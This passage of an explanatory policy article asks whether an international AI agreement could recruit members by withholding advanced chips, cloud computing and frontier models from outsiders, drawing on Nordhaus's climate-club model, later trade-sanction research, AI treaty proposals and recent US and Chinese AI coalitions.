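# Withholding chips, cloud and models as the penalty for staying out of an AI agreement

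## How does a climate club make joining pay?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would commit its members to limits on how they build or use the most capable systems, perhaps including a cap on the size of training runs or a duty to admit inspectors. A state could stay out, avoid those limits and still benefit from whatever safety they produce. But advanced AI depends on advanced chips, cloud access to those chips, and frontier models (models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given date), and most states have to get these from abroad. Members might therefore make staying out less attractive by supplying these AI inputs to one another and withholding them from other states until they join.

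The reasoning behind such a scheme comes from climate economics. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2018, proposed that states willing to cut emissions form a club, agree on a minimum carbon price, and put a small tariff on all imports from states outside it. He estimated how large the tariff has to be, which states would join, and where the scheme fails. Much of his model will not apply to chips unchanged, but its concepts help frame the question.

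### Why voluntary agreements stay small

A stable climate is a public good. No one can shut a country out of its benefits, and one country benefiting leaves no less for the others. A country that cuts its emissions bears the cost, but most of the benefit goes to other countries. Each country therefore does best by free-riding, which means letting the others cut their emissions without cutting its own.

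Nordhaus measures the problem with the social cost of carbon, the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does worldwide. In the simplest version of his model, a country acting only in its own interest sets a carbon price equal to that damage multiplied by its share of world output. If the damage is $25 a ton, a country with a tenth of world output prices carbon at $2.50. The average price across all countries depends on how concentrated the world economy is. Using actual national output figures, it is about 12 percent of the efficient price.

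Two countries can do better by acting as one, since each then counts the other's damage along with its own. But other countries would not keep joining until everyone was inside, if costs rise with the square of effort, as Nordhaus assumes. Suppose there are ten identical countries. Making x units of effort costs a country x²/2, and every country, itself included, gains 1 from each unit. Alone, a country makes one unit. A group of m countries that maximises its joint welfare has each member make m units, because each unit now benefits m members. From the group's effort, each member nets m² − m²/2, which is m²/2. If one member leaves, the rest scale back to m − 1 units each, and the leaver still gains (m − 1)² from their effort, plus a net ½ from its own single unit.

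In a pact of two countries, each gets 2 by staying and would get 1.5 by leaving. With three members, each gets 4.5 either way. With four, each gets 8 by staying but would get 9.5 by leaving, so the pact is unstable. If all ten countries cooperated, each would get 50, compared with 9.5 if none did, but a country would get 81.5 if it alone left.

Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox. Voluntary agreements on a global public good end up either having few members or requiring little of them. If countries are identical, only groups of two or three hold together, however many countries there are and however bad the damage. Dutta and Mateen (2025) also find a maximum of three in their formal analysis of the club. Nordhaus also simulated the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set binding targets for rich countries and no penalty for staying out. He started with the countries that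 originally had targets, and the coalition dissolved in every simulation.

Members could in principle pay outsiders to join. Nordhaus rules this out because a group that can divide its surplus freely can always redivide it. If three countries share 300 equally, two of them can vote for a split of 110, 110 and 80, and the country left with 80 can then make a counteroffer. In Dutta and Mateen's model, however, payments from members to nonmembers raise the size of the club to half of all countries, and full participation becomes possible if nonmembers can pay too. A penalty may therefore not be the only way to build a large club, though Nordhaus's result depends on one.

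### The participation condition

Nordhaus sets four conditions for a successful club. Its members share something like a public good. Each member is better off in the club, even after paying dues. Members can exclude or penalise outsiders at relatively low cost to themselves, and no member wants to leave. Military alliances and the trading system meet all four conditions reasonably well. A climate treaty alone has no means of exclusion, because outsiders also benefit from a stable climate, and the tariff is meant to provide one.

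If a penalty hurts the club as much as the outsider, the outsider has good reason to doubt that the club will use it. A small tariff avoids this problem because it tends to raise the price of the levying state's exports relative to its imports (its terms of trade), so members gain by carrying out the threat.

A state's decision then comes down to one comparison. It joins when

P + G ≥ C

where P is the penalty that it avoids by joining, G is whatever it gains from being inside, and C is the net cost of the obligations, meaning what the state spends on meeting them less the benefit that its own extra effort brings back to it. All three are amounts as the government sees them. Nordhaus has states pursue their perceived national interest, and he allows that their estimates may turn out wrong. Without a tariff, P and G are both zero in his model, C is positive for every region, and nobody joins.

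A tariff can make joining a climate club better than staying out because it threatens the outsider's trade, a separate issue from the climate. Nordhaus distinguishes internal penalties, which use only the moves of the original game, from external ones, which involve stakes outside it. If a state refuses to protect whales, hunting more whales in response would be an internal penalty, and it would harm the states imposing it. A duty on the state's exports would be an external penalty. Withholding AI inputs fits the distinction less neatly because it reduces the outsider's income, as a tariff does, but also changes the activity that an AI agreement is meant to govern.

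The same thinking explains why he taxes all of the outsider's goods at one rate. Most earlier proposals would have taxed imports by their carbon content. The United States exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates, so such a duty would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. A uniform rate ignores how dirty each product is, but it applies to everything the outsider sells to the club.

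### What the tariff does to one country's accounts

To find out how large the tariff has to be, Nordhaus built C-DICE, a model of coalitions, climate and trade. It has 15 regions, which are either single countries, such as China and India, or groups, such as the European Union. Each region has its own output, emissions, cost curve for cutting emissions, and trade with the others. The model covers one period, centred on 2011, and each region chooses once whether to adopt the club's target carbon price at home or keep the low price that suits its own interests. Members trade with one another free of penalty and levy the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders. Outsiders do not retaliate, and no region pays another to join.

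In his worked example, the target carbon price is $25 a ton, all other high-income countries are already in the club, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | Joins | Stays out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.6 |
| Climate damage avoided | +10.7 | +7.3 | +3.4 |
| Net result with no tariff | −1.2 | +7.0 | −8.2 |
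| Effect of a 4 percent tariff on trade | +36.7 | −15.6 | +52.3 |
| Net result with a 4 percent tariff | +35.5 | −8.6 | +44.1 |

If the United States joins, it spends $11.6 billion more on cutting emissions than it would outside. Its own cuts spare it a further $3.4 billion of climate damage, so C, the net cost of joining, is $8.2 billion. With no tariff, the United States is better off staying out and taking the $7.3 billion of avoided damage that comes mostly from other countries' cuts.

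A 4 percent tariff would make joining pay for the United States. As an outsider, it would lose $15.6 billion (P), chiefly through worse terms of trade. As a member, it would levy the tariff on the remaining outsiders and gain $36.7 billion (G). P and G together exceed C by $44.1 billion.

About 70 percent of the incentive to join in this example is G, the proceeds of penalising others. G shrinks as more states join, and the last state to decide has only P to weigh against C because no other outsiders are left to tax. Nordhaus calculates that if the United States were the only holdout, it would lose $10 billion a year to a 2 percent tariff from all the other regions. That is more than the $8.2 billion, but not by much.

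### Where the club succeeds and where it fails

Nordhaus then ran 44 regimes, combining four target prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton) with eleven tariffs, from zero to 10 percent in one-point steps. In every regime he set the target price equal to the global damage from a ton of carbon, so full participation would be the efficient outcome. The 15 regions can form 32,768 coalitions. His algorithm starts from one of them, moves a random set of regions in or out, keeps the change if every region that moved is better off, and repeats this until no such move remains. The resulting coalition is stable against groups of regions acting together as well as against single defectors. The algorithm found a stable coalition in all but six of the 44 regimes.

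Without a tariff, no region joins, whatever the carbon price. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent (the article gives both figures) is enough to get every region to join. At $50, a 5 percent tariff secures more than 90 percent of the possible gain. With a 6 percent tariff at that price, two regions stay out and the world gains $228 billion a year, while the damage to trade wastes only $0.7 billion.

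The club fails when the target carbon price is $100. Even a 10 percent tariff does not get every country to join, and at mid-range tariffs the average global carbon price ends up lower than under a $50 target.

A higher target carbon price makes membership more expensive but leaves the tariff penalty unchanged. A country that bears a tenth of global damage must raise its carbon price from $2.50 to $25 in a moderate regime, and from $10 to $100 in the ambitious one. Since costs rise roughly with the square of the price, a target four times as high costs about sixteen times as much. In the American example, the cost rises from $8.2 billion to about $130 billion, while the penalty, P, stays at $15.6 billion because it does not depend on the carbon price. Each state that stays out also shrinks the market from which the club excludes outsiders, which lowers P for all of them and makes more states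 willing to accept it.

The regions that join most readily are those with low C and high P. Over the 40 regimes with a positive tariff, Canada joins in 88 percent and the European Union in 83. China and Russia join in 63 percent, India in 53, and South Africa, with its coal-heavy economy, in 45. How much members gain from tariffs is hard to estimate, but it has little effect on the results. Nordhaus varied the best tariff for a country to levy over a sixfold range and almost nothing changed. When he varied the cost of cutting emissions by a factor of three, the results for the $50 and $100 targets changed considerably. For a club of this kind, a bad estimate of C therefore does more harm than a bad estimate of how profitable the penalty is. This is a problem for an AI agreement, because nobody has a cost curve for obligations that states have yet to negotiate.

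Nordhaus offers all this as an extended example and warns that linking climate policy to tariffs could damage a trading system that took decades to build. He wants trade law amended to allow the tariffs, with a clause that forbids outsiders to retaliate. Much of the later work is about what happens without that clause.

### Conditional denial and embargo

If a climate club works, every state joins and none pays the tariff. The tariff is a threat that a state can avoid by signing, which distinguishes a club from most of what people call sanctions.

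Conditional denial means withholding a good until the outsider joins, then supplying it. In an embargo, the good is withheld to weaken a state, with no terms on which that state could join and receive supplies. The two may look identical when shipments stop, but they differ greatly in the participation condition, where P is the gap between how the club treats a state outside it and how it would treat the same state inside. Suppose that doing without advanced chips costs a country $100 billion a year and that the obligations of an AI agreement would cost it $40 billion. Under conditional denial, it should join. Under an embargo, P is zero because the country loses the $100 billion whether or not it signs, and signing would only cost it another $40 billion.

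A severe penalty can still give its target no reason to join. The target must find the promise of supply as believable as the threat of denial, and a government that says it wants to keep a rival permanently behind will struggle to make that promise convincingly. Past embargoes can show how much a target lost without the good and how quickly it found substitutes, but not whether it would have accepted terms it was never offered.

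*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour 2025, *Econometrica*) estimates how much more border taxes achieve when countries can escape them by joining a climate club. Without a club, each government taxes imports according to their carbon content and asks nothing of the exporting state. Even when every government sets these taxes as well as it can, they deliver only 3.4 percent of the emission cuts that full cooperation would add. With a club, members tax imports from countries outside it and lift the taxes on those that join. This achieves between 33 and 68 percent of the reduction under globally optimal carbon pricing, depending on who founds the club.

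### What happens when outsiders hit back

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also dropped the ban on retaliation. In their model of 19 countries and regions and 18 industries, a core group moves first. Members set the trade taxes on outsiders that benefit members most, and outsiders respond with the trade taxes that benefit themselves most. The members' taxes are much higher than Nordhaus's, with a median of about 17 percent. The economists then looked for the highest carbon price at which every country still joins.

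With the European Union as the only founder, that price is $36 a ton, and global emissions fall by 13.4 percent. With the United States as a second founder, the price is $53 and emissions fall by 18.6 percent. If China is also a founder, the club can ask for $89 and emissions fall by 28 percent, compared with 41 percent under the best possible worldwide policy. In these results, the club survives retaliation but is limited by the size of the founders' market, which sets P for the first states to decide. When those states join, they add their own markets to the threat. When the European Union and the United States are the founders, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey join early, China joins late, and Australia and India join last.

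Members in this model could penalize outsiders more harshly than they do. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour note that penalties harsher than those that serve the members' own interest would have an uncertain effect, because they would make staying out worse (P rises) but also make membership less attractive (G falls). A club that harms itself to punish outsiders may therefore gain fewer members than one would expect from the severity of its penalties.

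*The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany 2025), a University of Chicago working paper, models a planner who sets a climate club's carbon tax, tariff and membership together. The best club has a carbon tax of about $110 a ton and a tariff of about 50 percent on outsiders, and it leaves out Russia and some other former Soviet states, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Nigeria. Without free-riding, the tax would be about $130. Bourany's results are close to Nordhaus's at low tariffs. With a tariff below 5 percent, no broad club survives a carbon tax above $30. The two sets of results differ at high tariffs, where in Bourany's model even 50 percent does not get some states to join.

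Tariffs fail to bring in some countries because the penalty, P, has a ceiling. A tariff can at most cost a country its gains from trade with the club, and once trade has stopped, a higher rate adds nothing. Bourany estimated that ceiling by modeling a 500 percent tariff imposed on one country by all the others. Europe, China, Japan and South Korea would lose more than 5 percent of their consumption, while Russia and the Middle East, which trade less, would lose less. He compared these losses with what a country would gain by leaving a worldwide carbon tax of $131, which ranges from 1.5 percent for Europe to nearly 4 percent for Russia and the Middle Eastern producers. For the main oil and gas exporters, the cost of joining, C, is larger than any P a general tariff can produce.

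A narrower penalty works better. In Bourany's model, when the club can put tariffs on oil and gas specifically, the exporters join and the club reaches full participation at the globally optimal tax. The penalty's effect depends on how exposed a state is in the particular good, which is somewhat encouraging for a penalty confined to chips and computing.

The other way to satisfy the condition is to lower C, because when abatement is cheaper, the same penalty can induce more of it. Nordhaus (2021), in *Dynamic climate clubs*, extended his model over time and concluded that tariff penalties combined with rapid progress in low-carbon technology can achieve governments' stated goals.

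Studies of retaliation agree about large clubs but differ about small ones. In Bourany's baseline, outsiders do not retaliate. When he lets them retaliate together, membership becomes harder to hold at high carbon taxes and moderate tariffs, but a club that is already large can bring everyone in by threatening a trade war too damaging for outsiders to bear. Hagen and Schneider (2021), in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management*, found a threshold in club size. If outsiders retaliate, sanctions make membership less attractive in a small coalition and more attractive in a large one. Even when the club grows, the extra distortion of trade can leave the world worse off. In Hagen and Schneider's summary, sanctions cannot succeed unless both Europe and the United States belong to the club. Their 2022 paper is titled *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions*.

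This is hard to reconcile with Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, in which the European Union on its own founds a club that every country joins, while facing retaliation from the start. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour probably get this result partly because they lower the carbon price until everyone joins, so a weak founder leads to a modest target of $36 instead of a failed club. If so, a small group of founders can either ask for little or recruit other large markets before it threatens anyone.

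## Which AI coalitions would withhold inputs from outsiders?

An AI club would threaten outsiders with the loss of advanced chips, cloud computing and frontier models, so its strength would depend on how much of the world's supply its members control. This differs from a climate club, which threatens to restrict access to its members' markets and is therefore stronger the more they buy. Since 2023 several researchers have drafted agreements that would withhold AI inputs from outsiders. Governments have also set up similar-looking export rules and coalitions, but none yet offers AI inputs in return for commitments on AI safety.

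### How to withhold chips, cloud and models

Chips have the most concentrated supply of the three inputs. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. These figures come from the notes to a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control have between 6 and 59 each, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

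A government withholds chips by requiring exporters to hold a licence and then refusing to grant one. Until November 2026, the United States required licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the US also required them for buyers anywhere that belonged to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, but not for other buyers.

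Refusing a licence stops new deliveries at once but leaves the outsider with the chips it already has. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a country with a large stock would fall behind gradually, while one about to build its first large data centre would be affected immediately. Withholding the machines that make chips takes longer to have an effect, because existing factories keep running, but the effect also lasts longer, because a factory can produce chips for many years.

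A country without enough chips can rent them through the cloud. The largest providers are American, but they have data centres worldwide, and many other companies rent out chips. A government can therefore restrict cloud access by attaching conditions to the chips that data centres buy. Under the US rule of November 2026, for example, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to Chinese companies. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already installed if the data centre later starts to serve such customers. A cloud cutoff would take effect quickly, because customers who rent chips have no hardware to fall back on.

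A few American companies control most frontier models. Customers usually use these models over the internet, so a company can withhold one by refusing to open an account or by closing an existing one, which ends access the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic already decline to serve customers in China. Governments have less direct control over access. They can restrict exports of a model's weights (its trained parameters), which stops outsiders from obtaining a copy but not from sending questions to a copy in the United States. Once a developer has published the weights, as many Chinese companies do, nobody can withhold the model.

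A club can cut a member that breaks the rules off from cloud services and hosted models within days, and restore access just as fast, but it cannot recall chips it has already delivered. Cloud and model access are therefore better suited than chips to a promise that depends on members following the rules, even though governments have the most legal control over chips.

### What the proposals ask of members

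In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify that jurisdictions, rather than companies, meet common standards for AI oversight. States would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export inputs such as specialised chips to those jurisdictions. This is the AI proposal closest to Nordhaus's, because its first penalty applies to what the outsider sells.

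Later proposals rely more on withholding inputs. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggested that the United States and its democratic allies form a group with three commitments: regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and prevent nonmembers from undercutting the first two. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with a certified system of frontier AI regulation could import the most advanced chips.

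The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website is similar but gives more detail on what nonparties could buy.

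| Proposal | What members must do | What outsiders lose | How an outsider gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Meet international standards for AI oversight | Sales to members of goods made with AI, and possibly chips | Its jurisdiction passes certification |
| O'Keefe | Regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep high-risk systems from nonmembers | Chips, and possibly large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models | It accepts all three commitments |
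| Belfield | Regulate frontier AI under international monitoring | Imports of the most advanced chips | An international agency certifies its regulation |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban large training runs, restrict AI research and open chip clusters to monitoring | Chips and chipmaking equipment, with economic sanctions in reserve | It accepts the same limits and monitoring |
| Treaty on If Anyone Builds It | Keep AI chips under monitoring and within agreed uses | Chips and chipmaking equipment, and possibly cloud and model access | It becomes a party |

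Most states could easily meet the obligations in O'Keefe's and Belfield's schemes, because both schemes apply only to frontier AI, which Belfield expects to involve five to ten of the world's biggest companies. His regulations would eventually require those companies to assess the risks of a large training run before starting it, protect model weights from theft, open data centres to audit and submit new models for independent testing. A government with no such company on its territory could pass these rules without burdening anyone, and it would keep its chip imports in return. Its C in the participation condition is therefore close to zero, so even a modest P should be enough.

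The few states with frontier developers are the hardest to draw in. They bear most of the burden, and they are the most likely to control some of the inputs or to be building their own supply. O'Keefe notes that China was already trying to create an independent chip industry in 2024. A club could therefore attract a hundred members without changing much about how anyone builds frontier AI.

O'Keefe also worries that governments inside the club may go easy on their national champions, and that regulating their own military or intelligence projects may be harder still. He suggests that international inspectors and other member states check each country's compliance, and that countries that fail be expelled and lose access to AI hardware and software. This makes the threat of denial useful after a state has joined as well as before. But it works only if the other members are willing to expel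 a state that may be an important ally or supplier.

### When the obligations reduce the value of the inputs

Members of the MIRI agreement would have to give up far more. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. Members would also have to use monitored facilities for any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

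Members of a club that asks for a halt to AI progress could still run existing models and train small ones, but chips are worth less to a government that may not use them to build a better model. A higher carbon price leaves a climate club's tariff penalty unchanged, but stricter AI rules reduce the value of what an AI club supplies. This reduction makes the participation condition harder to meet, whether it is counted as a higher C or a lower P.

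Suppose that unrestricted access to advanced chips is worth $100 billion a year to a country, but members of an agreement get access only for approved uses, which is worth $30 billion. If the country would otherwise have no chips, joining gains it $30 billion, not $100 billion. If it can make inferior chips at home and use them without limits, and these are worth $40 billion, it does better to stay out, even before counting the cost of inspections. These invented figures show why a denial that looks severe in trade statistics may have little effect on a state's decision.

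Scher and colleagues expect governments to join mainly because they come to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, rather than because of this exchange. Access to AI infrastructure and security would be added benefits, and governments that still refused would face sanctions. A government that believes in the danger would value the halt itself highly, so the net cost of its own restraint may be small or even negative. MIRI and its critics therefore disagree about C as well as about the danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was concerned enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

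### Denial as an incentive and as containment

Every proposal that centres on chips has a second reason to withhold them. O'Keefe and the MIRI researchers want to stop outsiders from building dangerous systems, whether or not losing chips persuades them to join. Stopping dangerous development and persuading outsiders to join often require the same policy, but the policies differ when an outsider signs.

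A club that wants to reward joining should supply new members promptly and generously, but one that wants containment should hold back anything a state could misuse after leaving. The treaty on If Anyone Builds It tries to do both. It presumes that parties may buy chips from one another but makes no such presumption for chipmaking equipment, because a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. This precaution is sensible, but it means the club would not promise new members the input they might value most, since a chip industry of their own would protect them from being cut off later.

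O'Keefe sees the same problem in sharing benefits. If a club gave a poorer state chips and model weights, that state could leave and keep them. Other forms of help he lists include cash, subsidised access to hosted models, dedicated computing capacity for running them, and help adapting them to local needs. A club could withdraw most of these, which makes them safer to give, but a government that fears dependence on the United States may value them less for the same reason.

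By default, the treaty on If Anyone Builds It lets nonparties rent chips located in member countries, since inspectors there could check that nobody uses them for prohibited training. The notes suggest that members could go further and ban nonparties from renting chips or using models through an API, the interface by which outside software sends requests to a model. This would raise P considerably for states with few chips of their own, but it would also push their AI work out of monitored data centres and towards whatever hardware they could find elsewhere.

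The proposals also differ on who should found the club. O'Keefe wants to begin with the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the AI chip supply chain. He leaves open whether nondemocracies could ever join. If they could not, withholding chips from China would be an embargo that no Chinese concession on AI safety could end.

Scher and colleagues instead start with both rivals, the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries halted without binding anyone else, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two governments would sit on an executive council that controls the agreement, and together they would probably attract nearly every other state. This arrangement seems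 to put more pressure on third countries, since they would have no rival supplier to turn to. However, withholding inputs plays almost no part in bringing in the two founders, whose agreement is the hardest to get.

### The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers

None of these proposals has reached negotiation. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, is the closest any government has come to a worldwide system for rationing AI inputs. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes it as a three-tier licensing system for AI compute.

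The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 close allies, which could import advanced chips almost without restriction. The bottom tier contained China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, to which the rule in effect barred exports. Most countries were in the middle tier. Each of these could import up to about 50,000 advanced chips, according to the White House fact sheet published with the rule, not counting small orders or chips imported under special authorisations for approved data centre companies. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the model-weight control ended when the department formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

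Access to inputs depended on a country's standing under this rule, but Washington decided that standing. Allies received chips without signing a new agreement, and no agreement was available to countries in the bottom tier. Only middle-tier governments could negotiate, and they could double their limit to about 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement with the United States that aligned their policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy.

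This was a form of conditional denial that would have applied to more than a hundred countries, but its main conditions served to keep chips and models away from China and other adversaries. A government did not have to limit training runs or require safety tests on new models to qualify. With different conditions, the same system of limits could have supported an agreement like Belfield's, which suggests that the legal means of enforcing an AI club's agreement are easier to create than the agreement itself.

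### Pax Silica has members but does not ration chips

The Trump administration took a different approach with Pax Silica, a coalition of governments that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The signatories of its founding declaration agreed to reduce their dependence on suppliers that might coerce them, invest together and protect sensitive technologies, according to Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026). By October 2026, 25 parties had signed the declaration, which is not binding.

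Pax Silica, unlike the Diffusion Rule, is a coalition that states can join. Its benefits are mostly commercial. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and the State Department has promised faster handling of their AI-related cargo through Panama. The Atlantic Council finds that the coalition chooses members for what they can contribute, such as Australian minerals or Japanese chip manufacturing, and is less interested than the Biden administration was in restricting access to frontier AI.

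Joining Pax Silica does not appear to require a government to adopt US export controls either. The Netherlands signed in June 2026 while its trade minister was in Washington to lobby against a bill that would restrict sales to China by the Dutch company ASML, the world's only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (IO+, 2026) reports that the Dutch government continued to oppose unilateral American controls after joining. The Netherlands could therefore become a member without settling its disagreement with the US over export controls, the issue that would matter most to an AI club.

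Also in June, 35 countries and regions signed a separate statement on what the United States calls the AI Opportunity Partnership. It covers research, computing infrastructure, energy and minerals. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* includes "pro-innovation regulation" among its aims. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, as saying at the signing that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". This is nearly the opposite of what O'Keefe or Belfield would ask members to promise.

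On November 15, 2026, ten of the participants went further by agreeing to the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. The ten governments agreed on a broad definition of the technologies and infrastructure they should protect, including technologies whose misuse could threaten their security. They also resolved to set up working groups, whose proposed subjects include supply chain cooperation and the security of "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. The declaration does not make access to chips, cloud or models depend on membership, and it contains no obligation to test AI systems or limit their development.

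The United States restricts chip exports to some members of Pax Silica. On the day of the declaration, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports, announced the new rule on cloud access. The rule also introduced licence requirements, with some exceptions, for chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which had both just signed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that Singapore and four other countries were included because of the risk that chips would end up in China. A country's supply of chips thus depends on how Washington judges that risk, and signing a Pax Silica declaration does not exempt it. For chips, the penalty for staying out of Pax Silica is currently close to zero.

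### China's organisation and the letter about joining both

China has its own coalition, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine governments signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026. According to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, Beijing says WAICO's purpose is to promote international cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. These are aims rather than obligations. Neither that article nor *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British security think tank RUSI, reports that members get chips or models that China withholds from other states.

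China would struggle to reserve its models for members while its companies publish the weights. Xi Jinping has promoted open-weight technology as part of the organisation's appeal, and a state can download such a model without joining. But in August 2026 Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. If it adopted them, it could offer access to those models to members alone.

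Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and is the only country known to have joined both. On August 14, Reuters reported on an undated State Department letter, drafted for the 35 signatories of the June statement, that would make governments choose. The draft said members of Pax Silica could not also take part in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. It did not name China, but a US official confirmed the purpose to Reuters.

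The State Department does not appear to have sent the letter. It declined to comment on the leak. A week later it had still not publicly adopted the position, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). In October RUSI still counted Kazakhstan as a member of both organisations, and there are no later reports of the department sending the letter or expelling anyone.

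If it did send the letter, Pax Silica would come closer to being a club, because governments would have to meet a condition to remain members. That condition would be loyalty in the rivalry with China. Kazakhstan could meet it by leaving WAICO, and could then break every safety standard that O'Keefe proposes and remain a member in good standing.

Even this limited demand met resistance. A few days after the leak, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to jointly develop an AI platform for research. Uzbekistan has signed the WAICO agreement but also wants American technology. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that an Uzbek presidential aide said US companies offered the most advanced chips and models while China offered much cheaper open ones. "We would like to have access to both," he said.

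Kazakhstan could also withhold supplies in return. It mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the origin of 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American reactor operators, and Washington welcomed it into Pax Silica largely for its minerals. Expelling it would not automatically stop those shipments, but it would endanger the cooperation the coalition was meant to secure. A small tariff benefits the states that levy it, but a coalition gains no such benefit from expelling a state it recruited for its materials.

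## How does denying an export differ from taxing an import?

A tariff and an export ban both punish an outsider by reducing its trade with the club, but they have opposite effects on the club's income. A large importer can make money from a small tariff, while a seller that refuses an order gives up the profit on it. In Nordhaus's American example, most of the incentive to join came from the money members make by levying the tariff, and a club that denies AI inputs would not collect that money.

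### Why a small tariff pays

Suppose a club buys 100 tons of steel from an outsider at $100 a ton and then imposes a 4 percent duty. If the outsider could sell all of that steel elsewhere for $100, it would keep its price and the club's buyers would pay $104. But if the club is a large customer, the outsider has to lower its price to keep the business. Say it accepts $98, so the club's buyers pay about $102 including the duty and buy 96 tons instead of 100.

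The club's treasuries collect $376. Its buyers lose about $188 because they pay more and get slightly less steel, so the club as a whole gains about $188. The outsider loses about $196. In effect, the outsider's steelmakers pay half of the duty.

A higher tariff reduces trade more, and beyond a certain rate, called the optimal tariff, the club loses more from the lost trade than it gains from the lower price. For a country too small to affect world prices, the optimal tariff is zero. Nordhaus models this as a curve that rises to a peak and then falls, with parameters from a trade model by the economist Ralph Ossa.

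Nordhaus considers this a critical advantage over other sanctions, which often hurt the country that imposes them. For example, European sanctions on Russian energy companies are likely to raise energy prices in Europe.

In Nordhaus's American example, taxing the remaining outsiders brings the United States $36.7 billion a year. Without that gain, the net benefit of joining falls from $44.1 billion to $7.4 billion. (He does not do this subtraction, but it follows from his figures.) The United States would still join, but it would stay out if the net cost of its obligations were about twice as high.

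Under a denial scheme, a member can even lose by penalising outsiders. A new member that exports AI inputs, such as South Korea or the Netherlands, would have to stop selling them to countries still outside the club. A new member that only buys chips gives up no sales and may find chips easier to get. Denial therefore makes membership least attractive to exporters, even though the club especially needs their cooperation.

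### What a ban costs the seller and the buyer

An export ban has the same effect on sales as an export tax so high that nobody buys. Economists can therefore analyse it with the tools they use for tariffs.

Suppose one company sells chips to a country whose buyers will pay p = a − bq for each of q chips. Here a is the highest price that any buyer would pay, and b is how much the price has to fall to sell one more chip. Each chip costs c to make. The company's profit, (a − bq − c)q, is highest when it sells (a − c)/2b chips at a price of (a + c)/2. At that point:

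- The seller's profit is (a − c)²/4b.
- The buyers' surplus, meaning what the chips are worth to them beyond what they pay, is (a − c)²/8b.

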